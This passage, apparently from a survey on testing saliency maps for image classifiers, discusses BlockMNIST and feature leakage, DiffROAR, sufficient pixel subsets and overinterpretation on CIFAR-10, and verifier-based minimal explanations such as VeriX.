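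Adversarial training may work like a penalty on derivatives, but when Gong and colleagues added such a penalty directly to ordinary training, the maps stayed unstructured, unlike those from adversarial training. The researchers blame the difficulty of optimising the penalty. Another possibility is that the approximation behind it, which treats the loss as linear around each image, leaves out something important.

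They also change the attacker's limits to get other kinds of map. For example, limiting the change to each patch of pixels as a whole penalises the derivatives patch by patch, which should favour connected regions. On ImageNette, the strongest version raised the Gini index to 0.53 but lowered DiffROAR to 0.40, far below its value under ordinary training. A training method designed to make maps more coherent can therefore leave them less informative, as measured by DiffROAR.

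In their last experiment, Gong and colleagues trained a bird classifier so that its gradient maps would match where experts look. As they strengthened this training, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map and the top 5% in the experts' gaze rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Such maps will look right to an expert, but because the training rewarded the match, it is no longer independent evidence that the classifier uses the same features as the expert. To find out whether the classifier now recognises a bird by its head, one would still have to cover the head and see whether the prediction changes.

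## Digits beside an empty block: a test where the right answer is known

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made BlockMNIST, a dataset of images in which they knew where the evidence was. An ordinary photograph doesn't come with a complete map of the evidence to compare a saliency map with. Covering the head in a photograph of a bird can show whether a classifier uses the head, but not everything else it uses. An outline of the bird may also be incomplete, because the classifier may rely on the background too, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out.

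### Two blocks in random order

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is at the top in about half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

A classifier can gain nothing from the null block. A pixel that carries no information by itself can still be useful if it helps cancel out noise in other pixels, as pixel 2 did in the earlier three-pixel example. The null block can't do this because it shares no noise with the digit.

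A classifier's predictions might still depend on useless pixels, so Shah and colleagues trained two networks, a convolutional ResNet18 and a fully connected network, and tested whether the null block affected their predictions. Both networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and almost all predictions stayed the same when the researchers set every pixel in the null block to zero. The block could still shift the class scores a little.

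### What the gradient maps marked

The gradient maps of the ordinary networks marked both the digit and the null block in all 40 printed examples. After adversarial training, the maps marked only the digit. The same happened with 2s and 4s, with 3s and 7s, and with all ten digits.

Shah and colleagues also measured what share of the highest-scoring pixels lay in the null block. A random ranking would put half of them there, since the blocks are the same size. The share was much lower for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones, but the paper gives these results only as curves.

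The evidence suggests that the marks are not left over from a network's random initial weights. On four ordinary image datasets, the gradients were at least ten times as large after training as before, and the two sets of values were uncorrelated.

### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call feature leakage, in which the map for one image also marks places where the signal lies in other images. A network trained on BlockMNIST has to look for a digit in both blocks, so its gradient map may mark both even though only one contains a digit.

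They tested this with BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. The null block has the same pattern as before, but no digit ever appears in its place. The gradient maps of ordinary networks trained on this dataset marked the digit and not the null block. This is strong evidence for leakage, because the only change was where the digit could appear.

They also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified model. An image is a row of places, and only the first half can contain the signal. In each image, one place in that half contains a fixed pattern, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. Everything else is weak noise. The classifier is a two-layer network with infinitely many hidden units that separates the classes by the largest possible margin. The theorem describes one such classifier, whose gradient is equally large at every place that could contain the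 signal and zero elsewhere.

A version with four single pixels and no noise shows how this works. In each image, either pixel 1 or pixel 2 is +1 or −1, and the other three pixels are 0. On these images, the classifier in the proof behaves like

class score = x₁ + x₂

up to a constant factor. For adversarial training, Shah and colleagues conjecture a classifier that adds up, for each pixel that could contain the signal,

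ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(−3x − 1)

The table shows both gradients for an image with the signal in pixel 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in this image | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contains the signal in other images | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient, ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary classifier's map marks pixel 2, which is empty in this image. In the other classifier, the "−1" works as a threshold, so a pixel close to 0 doesn't affect the score and its gradient is 0.

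The threshold also protects against attacks. Suppose the signal could be in any of ten pixels and an attacker can change each pixel by 0.3. The attacker lowers the signal from 1 to 0.7 and the nine empty pixels to −0.3. The simple sum is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, which gives the wrong class. With the threshold, the signal still contributes 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1 and the empty pixels contribute nothing, so the answer is still right.

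The theorem shows only that such an ordinary classifier exists, not that training finds it. The adversarial half is weaker because it rests on the conjecture, which Shah and colleagues state for attacks of size close to 0.5. An attack that large can push empty pixels past the threshold, which is enough to change the answer when there are three or more possible places. The numbers in the formula fit an attack of size 1/3.

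An earlier version of the paper includes an experiment with ten pixels, any one of which could contain the signal. The gradient map of an ordinary network ranked the informative pixel first in 5% of the images and last in 51%, whereas a random ranking would put it in each position 10% of the time. After adversarial training, the map ranked it first in every image.

### Whether the ordinary network ignores the null block

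Shah and colleagues found leakage in gradient maps and in example maps from five other methods: Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion.

The occlusion result is the most interesting because occlusion covers one small window at a time and records how the output changes. If it marks the null block, covering part of that block changed the output at least slightly.

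This is compatible with the finding that setting the whole block to zero hardly ever changed a prediction. Suppose two white pixels in the pattern have weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions to the class score cancel, so setting both to zero leaves the score unchanged, but setting only one to zero changes it by 1. The output could also change without changing the prediction.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* that leakage is a fault in the network, not the map, because an ordinary network wrongly uses the null block and Integrated Gradients reveals this. They edited a trained network's weights so that it would process an image with the unwanted pattern as it processes a cleaned copy. Editing with a single pair of images reduced their leakage score from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from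 99.17% to 99.03%.

Some independent evidence supports this view. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) added the letter A to MNIST images as a distractor, then added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network withstood noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The two kinds of network therefore differ in how they respond to a distractor, not just in how their maps look.

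Both sides may be partly right. An ordinary network doesn't need the null block to choose the class, but its output can be sensitive to changes there. A gradient map is meant to show sensitivity, so its marks on the null block may be accurate. But those marks don't show that the network found evidence for the class in this image's null block.

### A clear shape with no evidence in it

Someone who saw a map marking both the digit and the square pattern would probably conclude that the classifier had used both. The pattern has straight edges and forms a connected shape, so sharpness and coherence give no reason to doubt it. For some images, layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet18 marked only the null block, although this network almost never misclassifies an image.

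That method also marked the null block on BlockMNIST-Top, where that position never contains a digit. Leakage can't explain this, so the method must have some other problem with this network.

However, a mark on an empty area isn't always an error. In a handwritten 3, the gap on the left is evidence against an 8, so a faithful map may mark it. In BlockMNIST, an empty block isn't evidence for either class. A gradient map can mark both kinds of empty area, and a reader can't tell from the map alone whether a marked area is evidence.

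The adversarially trained networks' maps look right, and on BlockMNIST they correctly show where the evidence is. The ordinary networks' maps also show this correctly on BlockMNIST-Top. Whether an ordinary network's map could be trusted depended on where digits appeared in the rest of the training data, which a single map doesn't show.

### DiffROAR

CIFAR-10 has no null block, so Shah and colleagues used a variant of ROAR there. They ranked the values in each image by the size of their gradients, treating the three colour values of a pixel separately. They then trained one new network on images that kept only the top k% of the values, and another on images that kept only the bottom k%. All other values were set to zero. The score is

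DiffROAR(k) = test accuracy with the top k% − test accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive score means the high-scoring values carry more information about the class. A random ranking has an expected score of zero, because its top and bottom values are interchangeable.

For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the score was negative when k was below about 40%. The gradient map was worse than a random ranking there, because the values it ranked lowest were more useful to a new network than those it ranked highest. For adversarially trained networks, the score was positive for every k below 100%, and stronger attacks in training mostly raised it. The paper shows the CIFAR-10 scores only as curves, but it gives approximate figures for some other experiments. The appendix doesn't name the dataset for the last three rows.

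| Network | Values kept | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on ImageNet-10 | 5% | −5 points | +15 points |
| DenseNet121 | 20% | −5 points | +15 points |
| InceptionV3 | 20% | +2 points | +15 points |
| VGG11 | 20% | +1 point | +15 points |

All four ordinary networks score close to random or below it, though not all are below it. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary networks' scores were also about zero.

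Leakage by itself doesn't explain the negative scores. If the gradient were equally large wherever the signal could be, the ranking would be as good as random, not worse. The earlier version of the paper offers a possible reason. It proves that if training changes only the last layer of a wide two-layer network, the informative pixel gets a smaller gradient than any other. Nobody has shown that this happens in a ResNet50.

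Like ROAR, DiffROAR also has the weakness that the new networks may identify the class from the outline of the kept region, the leak that Rong and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. This should matter less at k = 50%, because the top and bottom masks are then exact opposites and their outlines contain the same information about the class. The adversarially trained networks still had positive scores at k = 50%.

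Without retraining, the ResNets showed the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial training, but the fully connected networks had positive scores with both kinds of training. Shah and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the unfamiliar look of the masked images.

### Newer tests with planted evidence

Researchers have since planted evidence in other images, including CIFAR-10 photographs. Yang and colleagues added a pattern to some training images of one class. An ordinary network then classified 94.42% of that class's clean test images correctly, and 100% of those with the pattern, so it had learned to use the pattern.

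In another experiment, they planted a trigger that made a CIFAR-10 network assign 99.94% of the marked images to a wrong class. They used a version of Integrated Gradients to find the layer most responsible and edited that layer. With one pair of images, this reduced the trigger's success rate to 1.34%, compared with 2.57% when they always edited the last layer. The layer scores therefore seem to contain some information about the network, but they don't show that a map of pixels would be accurate.

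A good saliency map should show how much the network relies on a planted feature, but one test suggests that maps can do this poorly. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark planted in a varying share of the images. As that share rose above 25%, the watermark's effect on accuracy grew from 3.6% to 50%, at which point the network ignored the animal completely. The watermark's average rank among 12 image segments moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. The maps detected the watermark early, which is useful, but hardly distinguished slight reliance from total reliance.

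*Feature salience* (2026) also tested an uninformative feature, using photographs of cats and dogs. In one dataset, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. Five saliency methods still marked the watermark in the second dataset. But the watermark covers part of the picture, and the network may need to detect it to classify the animal behind it. BlockMNIST avoids this ambiguity because its pattern never overlaps the digit.

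*Null importance* (2026) used plain MNIST to test how well saliency methods avoid marking pixels that have no influence on the network's output. It found that gradient × input gives clearer maps than the plain gradient because it lowers the scores of pixels close to the black baseline. That wouldn't solve the problem on BlockMNIST, where the pattern in the null block isn't black.

### Simple evidence and imperfect networks

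Planted evidence is much simpler than natural evidence. In BlockMNIST, the digit and the useless pattern never overlap, and the digit has only two possible positions. A frog in a CIFAR-10 photograph can be almost anywhere, and the water around it may be weak evidence too. Leakage may well be worse in CIFAR-10 because the signal's position varies more, but the CIFAR-10 experiments don't test this directly. The DiffROAR results also cover only gradient maps, and the evidence of leakage for the other five methods is a set of example maps.

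A trained network also might not follow the rule built into the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that planted evidence gives a trustworthy answer only for handcrafted models, whose workings are known. These include the four-pixel classifier above but not a ResNet18.

Another option is to get the right answer from the trained network's behaviour. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a dataset of artificial birds made of parts such as beaks and wings. Testers change one part at a time and record how the network's prediction changes. On BlockMNIST, one could remove the null pattern piece by piece and record the class score each time, which would show how much of an ordinary network's map is wrong.

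## Small sets of pixels that suffice for the classifier but not for people

Even without planted evidence, a tester can find how few pixels a classifier needs by removing pixels for as long as the prediction stays the same. On CIFAR-10, about 25 of an image's 1,024 pixels were enough. People shown twice as many pixels, chosen in the same way, could rarely tell what was in the picture.

### Removing pixels and putting them back

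*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a search for a sufficient input subset, a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence at or above a chosen threshold when every other pixel is set to its average value in the dataset. Such a subset is close to Dabkowski and Gal's smallest sufficient region, but the search works directly on the classifier, without a mask network or a smoothness penalty.

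Trying every possible set of pixels would take far too long, so the search takes a shortcut:

1. Try removing each remaining pixel in turn, and permanently remove the one whose absence leaves the confidence highest.
2. Repeat until no pixels are left, and record the order of removal.
3. Put the pixels back in reverse order, and stop as soon as the confidence reaches the threshold.

Suppose an image has five pixels and the threshold is 0.8. The classifier's confidence is 0.1 for a blank image. Pixel 1 adds 0.5, pixel 2 adds 0.3 and pixel 5 subtracts 0.1. Pixels 3 and 4 have no effect together, but either one without the other subtracts 0.2.

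| Step | Visible pixels | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 |
| Remove pixel 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.9 |
| Remove pixel 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.7 |
| Remove pixel 4 | 1, 2 | 0.9 |
| Remove pixel 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Remove pixel 1 | None | 0.1 |

Putting back pixel 1 gives a confidence of 0.6, and adding pixel 2 gives 0.9, so the sufficient subset is pixels 1 and 2. A search that stopped when the confidence first fell below 0.8 would have returned pixels 1 to 4. Carter and colleagues found such a dip for a handwritten 9, so their search always continues to the end.

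Removing any single pixel from the result takes the confidence below the threshold. A smaller subset may still exist, because the search tries only a few of the possible combinations.

The method can then hide the first subset and search the remaining pixels for another. This gives two subsets of one stroke each for the earlier classifier that recognises a 7 by either stroke, but only one subset for the classifier that requires both. The method can therefore distinguish the two classifiers, unlike Dabkowski and Gal's mask.

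### Strokes on MNIST

On MNIST, Carter and colleagues compared a convolutional network (99.1% accuracy) with a fully connected one (98.3%), using a threshold of 0.7. They grouped the subsets for the digit 4 by the positions of their pixels. The convolutional network's subsets were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the fully connected network's pixels were spread all over it. A subset sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other.

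The search doesn't reward connected pixels, so the difference must come from the networks. Coherence can therefore be evidence about a classifier, but only if the method doesn't impose it.

On MNIST, each hidden pixel takes its average value over the dataset, so hiding a black pixel near the centre brightens it. The gap in the middle of a 0 can therefore be part of a sufficient subset, which is impossible when hidden pixels are replaced with black.

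### Twenty-five pixels of a photograph

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the search to three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They also kept the 5% of pixels (about 51) that the search removed last from each image, set the rest to the dataset mean, and trained new networks on these images alone.

| | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
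|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whole images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Average share of pixels needed for 99% confidence | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy on the selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy on a random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New network, trained and tested on the selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New network, trained and tested on a random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

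The second row covers only images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, which were 78 to 90% of the test set.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people. Because networks are often overconfident, the researchers also adjusted the networks' confidence levels to match their actual accuracy. The average subset then grew to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20, 3.5% for ResNet18 and 8.3% for VGG16, but with VGG16 only 23 images still reached 99% confidence.

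On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the selected 5% of pixels than about the whole image, by 0.012 to 0.035. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign of severe overinterpretation. But the search makes such a result more likely, because it first removes the pixels that count against the predicted class, like pixel 5 in the example. The high accuracy on the selected pixels is also unsurprising, since they were selected to preserve the network's prediction.

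The printed CIFAR-10 subsets are scattered dots, but it is less clear whether they tend to lie in the background. The pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom border, apparently because of how the program broke ties. When Carter and colleagues broke ties at random on 1,000 images, the selected pixels were closer to the centre.

Carter and colleagues' evidence about backgrounds comes mainly from ImageNet, where a network recognised a traffic light from pixels in the sky, and the subsets were concentrated along image borders. For these larger images, they used a faster, gradient-guided search that removes 100 pixels at a time. On CIFAR-10, a version of this search that removed one pixel at a time also favoured the edges, unlike the original search, so the border pattern may partly come from the method. Every subset is sufficient whichever search finds it, as Carter and colleagues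 reply, but that doesn't show that the network relies on the background when it sees the whole image.

### What people could recognise

Carter and colleagues asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. Each image appeared three times, with more of its pixels visible each time.

| Pixels visible | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
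| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and people classify about 94% of whole CIFAR-10 images correctly. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour explains why people do slightly better than guessing when shown 5% of the pixels, since blue pixels make a ship, a bird or an aeroplane more likely.

Four people are a small sample, but the gap between their 19% accuracy and the original networks' accuracy of over 90% is very large. The comparison with the retrained networks is less fair, because those networks were trained on 50,000 masked images and the people had no training. The search also selected pixels to suit a network. People might do much better with the same number of pixels in one patch around a frog's eye. The experiment shows that these particular pixels mean little to people, but it doesn't show that people always need more pixels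 than networks do.

### The trouble with blank images

The doubt about deletion tests applies here too, because a network's output on an image with 95% of its pixels hidden may be weak evidence of how it classifies whole photographs. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) acknowledges that almost every masked image in its search for sufficient pixels is unlike the training data.

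An experiment with text suggests that marked features can seem more sufficient when a classifier has never seen masked inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared an ordinary classifier of film reviews with one trained to handle masked words. Keeping only the words marked by LIME lowered the ordinary classifier's confidence by 2.0 points and the other's by 5.9.

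In Carter and colleagues' experiment, the original networks did no better than chance on random sets of pixels, so a mostly blank image doesn't produce correct answers by itself. But there are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels, so a search may find a set that happens to trigger the right output. Gupta and colleagues' search even found masks that made a classifier label a photograph of a bird as a frog.

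The selected pixels were also much less useful for classification by other networks. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own subsets correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained identically except for its random start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that a network could learn to use. Another possible explanation is that each subset depends on one network's peculiar response to blank images.

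Carter and colleagues answer the objection mainly with their retraining experiment. As in ROAR, they trained new networks on masked images, so the masked test images resembled the training data. These networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on whole images. Carter and colleagues infer that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that carry over from the training to the test images.

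### What the new networks may have learned

As with ROAR, the choice of pixels can reveal the first network's prediction, through their colours as well as the mask's outline. Suppose every photograph contains both blue and brown pixels, and the search keeps the blue ones when the first network predicts "ship" and the brown ones when it predicts "deer". A new network can then tell the two classes apart by colour, even though colour doesn't distinguish the whole photographs.

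*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage in a way that covers this case. A selection leaks the label if knowing which method chose the features changes the probability of a class beyond what the features' values already show. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations made for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true one to avoid revealing the right answer for misclassified images. But the prediction is right more than 90% of the time, so revealing it gives away almost as much as revealing the true class.

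Their supplement contains results that fit such a leak. They trained each kind of network on the pixels selected by each of the others.

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on whole images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

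A ResNet20 trained on whole images reaches 92.5% accuracy, but with only the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected, it reaches 94.9%. Hiding 95% of each photograph is unlikely to have made the network better at recognising the objects. The extra accuracy probably comes from ResNet18's choice of pixels, which reveals its predictions. Carter and colleagues see the table as evidence that the patterns don't depend on the type of network, but the results would look the same if the choice of pixels were revealing ResNet18's predictions.

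The new networks did badly on whole images, with accuracies of 21% for both ResNets and 42% for VGG16. Carter and colleagues explain that whole images are unfamiliar to a network trained on masked ones. That is reasonable, but the same objection applies to testing an ordinary network on masked images, which are unfamiliar to it.

The random pixels provide cleaner evidence, because a random choice can't reveal a prediction. New networks trained on them reached 50 to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate of guessing, so 51 scattered pixels contain real information about the class. It is unclear how much of the further rise to over 90% also comes from such information.

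On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 network reached 71.4% accuracy with the selected 10% of pixels and 64.5% with a random 10%. But when any of the network's five best guesses counted as correct, the random pixels did better, 85.4% to 83.7%. This reversal is what one would expect if the selection mainly revealed a single predicted class, although a ResNet50 didn't show it.

A direct test would be to run the search for a randomly assigned class instead of the predicted one. If a new network could learn to predict the assigned class from the selected pixels, the choice of pixels would be leaking that class.

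### What a smoothness penalty would hide

A set of 25 equally marked pixels in a CIFAR-10 image has a Gini index of 0.98, which makes it nearly as concise as an explanation can be. It also passes the sufficiency test for faithfulness. But it is neither coherent nor plausible, and most of the mask methods described earlier would never produce it.

A penalty on total variation discourages scattered pixels. If 25 marked pixels are isolated from each other and from the border, each differs from its four direct neighbours, so the total variation is 100. A solid 5 by 5 square has the same number of pixels but a total variation of only 20. A 25 by 25 square has a total variation of 100, the same as the isolated pixels, although it covers 61% of a CIFAR-10 image. A method with a strong smoothness penalty will therefore select a large, tidy region, even when a few scattered pixels are enough for the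 classifier.

Other methods rule out scattered pixels from the start. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) first divides an image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then looks for the smallest sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. The result is easier to look at, but it consists of patches even if the classifier needs only scattered pixels.

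Carter and colleagues warn that explanations designed to match people's expectations can mislead users into thinking that a model works as intended. But an unrestricted search can find accidental patterns that play no part in normal classification. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a smoothness penalty made it somewhat harder to find masks that supported a wrong class. The penalty may therefore exclude both accidental patterns and patterns the classifier normally uses, and a smooth mask doesn't show which kind was excluded. It would help to run the search on the same classifier with and without the penalty, and to report how many pixels each version needs.

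A preference for regions is easier to defend when it is part of the classifier. In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) train one network to select superpixels and another to classify the image from those superpixels alone. On CIFAR-10, their method, P2P, reached 94.5% accuracy with about 20% of the image, compared with 95.8% for a network given the whole image. The classifier never receives the pixel values of the hidden regions, so it can't use them.

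They argue against selecting single pixels because an evenly spaced grid that keeps 20% of the pixels does just as well (94.6%) and explains nothing. For CIFAR-10, this argument is weaker than it looks because they had enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels across, turning each original pixel into about 49. The grid keeps about ten of those 49, so it hides almost nothing. For the same reason, their 20% isn't comparable with Carter and colleagues' 5%.

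P2P also trains its two networks together, which can let the choice of regions encode the class, as Jethani and colleagues showed for single pixels. *Hide&Seek* (2026) finds that this encoding can occur under broader conditions than they showed, for example with any number of classes.

### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tried two ways to reduce overinterpretation. The first was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for a single one, and needed larger sufficient subsets. The second was input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. This also made the subsets larger. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1 to 3 points but raised it by 5 to 6 points on images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

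They count larger subsets as an improvement because people recognised more images when more pixels were visible, but an ensemble's larger subset isn't necessarily easier to recognise. If five networks each respond to a different set of 25 scattered pixels, the ensemble may need most of those 125 pixels, which could be just as meaningless to people. The printed examples do show ensemble subsets that include pixels from the individual networks' subsets.

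The gain from input dropout on damaged images is a better reason to use it than its effect on the explanations. The larger subsets are harder to interpret because dropout may have made the network rely on more of the image, or it may have made hidden pixels more familiar and so removed some accidental responses to them.

Adversarial training didn't solve the problem either. Carter and colleagues show small, scattered subsets of pixels that suffice for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, although such networks often have gradient maps that look much more sensible than those of normally trained networks.

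### Newer searches and conflicting sizes

A very concise explanation can still mark recognisable parts of an image. In selected examples from *EXP-CAM* (2025), about 2% of the pixels were enough to classify a photograph of an otter, and they lay mainly on its face and fur. On handwritten digits, the method kept only a few strokes.

Kelly and colleagues measured sufficient sets for 15 ImageNet networks on 1,000 images. Their search hides large blocks first, then divides the important ones into smaller pieces. The sets averaged about 5% of the image for some of the largest networks and 23 to 25% for three older Inception networks. Sets from different types of network overlapped little, which agrees with Carter and colleagues' finding that subsets found for one network rarely work for another.

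The sizes depend heavily on the search. For an Inception v3, Kelly and colleagues needed 24% of the image to keep the predicted class in first place. Carter and colleagues needed 9% to keep the confidence above 90%, which is a stricter condition. The two studies used different images and versions of the network, and Carter and colleagues included only confident predictions. Even so, the reported size is at best an upper limit on what the network needs.

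The studies also found opposite results for misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold they tried. In Kelly and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, misclassified images had larger sets, by 2.6% of the image area on average. Both groups suggest that the size could help reveal errors, but a user would first have to find out whether misclassified images have smaller or larger sets with their own classifier and search method.

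Some recent methods require more than sufficiency. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that also looks for pixels that are necessary for the prediction, and for sets that give exactly the same confidence as the whole image. Requiring the same confidence would exclude subsets that make a network more confident than the whole image does.

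The replacement value remains a problem, because pixels that suffice when the others are set to average values may not suffice when the others take different values. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) therefore distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency: with the other pixels set to one fixed replacement, with their values drawn at random, and for every value they could take within a given range.

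## Short explanations with a tested or proven guarantee

A sufficient reason is a set of pixels whose values guarantee the classifier's prediction, whatever values the other pixels take within a stated range. Carter and colleagues' subsets meet a weaker condition, because their search gives each hidden pixel only one replacement value. A range contains infinitely many images, so running the classifier on each one is impossible. Some researchers therefore prove the guarantee with verification software. Others train a network to select a sufficient reason itself, then test it by searching for values of the remaining pixels that change the prediction.

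The range usually lets every pixel move up or down by at most ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With ε = 0.05, a white pixel can fade only to 0.95.

### Minimal sets and smallest sets

The whole image is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for small ones. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a sufficient reason minimal if dropping any one pixel makes it insufficient. A minimal reason can still contain more pixels than another sufficient reason for the same image.

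Suppose a linear classifier scores its predicted class 1.1 points above the runner-up. Changing pixel 1 within the allowed range can reduce this lead by up to 0.2 points, pixel 2 by up to 0.4, pixel 3 by up to 0.6 and pixel 4 by up to 1.0.

| Pixels held fixed | Largest drop the others can cause | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 1.0 | Yes |
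| 4 | 1.2 | No |

The set of pixels 1, 2 and 3 is minimal, because freeing any of them allows a drop of at least 1.2. But two pixels are enough if one is pixel 4. Pixels 1 and 4 form one of the smallest sets, even though pixel 1 has the least influence, so a pixel in a smallest set doesn't necessarily matter more than those outside it.

Finding a minimal set takes only one pass through the pixels, because if freeing a pixel can change the prediction, it still can after more pixels are freed. This shortcut doesn't work with a single replacement value, since adding a pixel to the set can then lower the confidence. In the earlier five-pixel example, adding pixel 4 to pixels 1 and 2 lowered it from 0.9 to 0.7.

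Finding the smallest set is much harder, because an MNIST image has about 10²³⁶ possible sets of pixels. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks even with one fixed replacement value, which means that no known method is fast in every case. With a range of values, the problem is believed to be harder still, because even checking one proposed set is difficult.

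For n pixels, guaranteeing a set within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest is just as hard as finding the smallest. For MNIST, √n is 28, and a factor of 28 would mean 280 pixels instead of 10. These theorems describe the worst case as n grows, and Bassan and colleagues point out that they don't directly limit how fast a practical shortcut runs.

### One digit, 784 questions

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, find minimal sets with a program that questions a verifier about one pixel at a time. For an MNIST digit, it works as follows:

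1. Invert each pixel separately, so that black becomes white, and record how much the classifier's confidence falls. Sort the pixels from the least to the most sensitive.
2. Take the next pixel in this order. Let it and all the pixels already found irrelevant vary by up to ε, and hold the rest fixed.
3. Ask the verifier whether any image in this range gets a different prediction.
4. If there is none, add the pixel to the irrelevant ones. If there is one, put the pixel in the explanation and save the image as a counterfactual, an example of a change that alters the prediction.
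5. Repeat until no pixels are left.

Deletion by painting pixels black has no effect on the black pixels in MNIST images, and inverting the pixels avoids this problem. The pixel order determines which minimal set the program finds. In the example above, starting with the least sensitive pixel gives pixels 3 and 4, while starting with the most sensitive gives pixels 1, 2 and 3.

ReLUs make verification difficult. If each ReLU were fixed as active or inactive, the network would be linear and easy to check, but every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. Many modern verifiers therefore first calculate a conservative lower bound on the predicted class's lead. If the bound is above zero, the prediction is safe. If not, they split the problem into two cases, with one ReLU active or inactive, and calculate a bound for each.

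Wu and colleagues allowed changes of 5% on MNIST. The table compares their sets with those from LIME and from Anchors, a method that selects whole segments of an image.

| | Average size in pixels | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive first | 180.6 | 175 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 |
| VeriX, with a faster but incomplete verifier | 330.8 | 106 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9 |
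| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 |

An incomplete verifier sometimes can't determine whether a pixel can be left out, and VeriX then has to include it in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient, but it contains pixels that a better verifier would have ruled out. In this experiment, the explanation grew by 150 pixels, so a reader could easily mistake the verifier's limits for a property of the classifier.

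The comparison with Anchors is less fair because it sets a test result against a proof. Wu and colleagues overlaid Anchors' explanations with other images from the dataset, and only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations kept their prediction through all 1,000 overlays. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but that figure comes from its proof, which covers only pixel changes of up to 5%. Overlaying another digit changes many pixels by far more.

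The networks were also tiny. The printed MNIST maps come from a network with two hidden layers of 10 units and an accuracy of 92.26%. In a separate timing test with ε = 3%, VeriX took 161 seconds per digit for a network of this size, 616 seconds for one with 30 units per layer, and 83 minutes for a small convolutional network.

### Marks on the background

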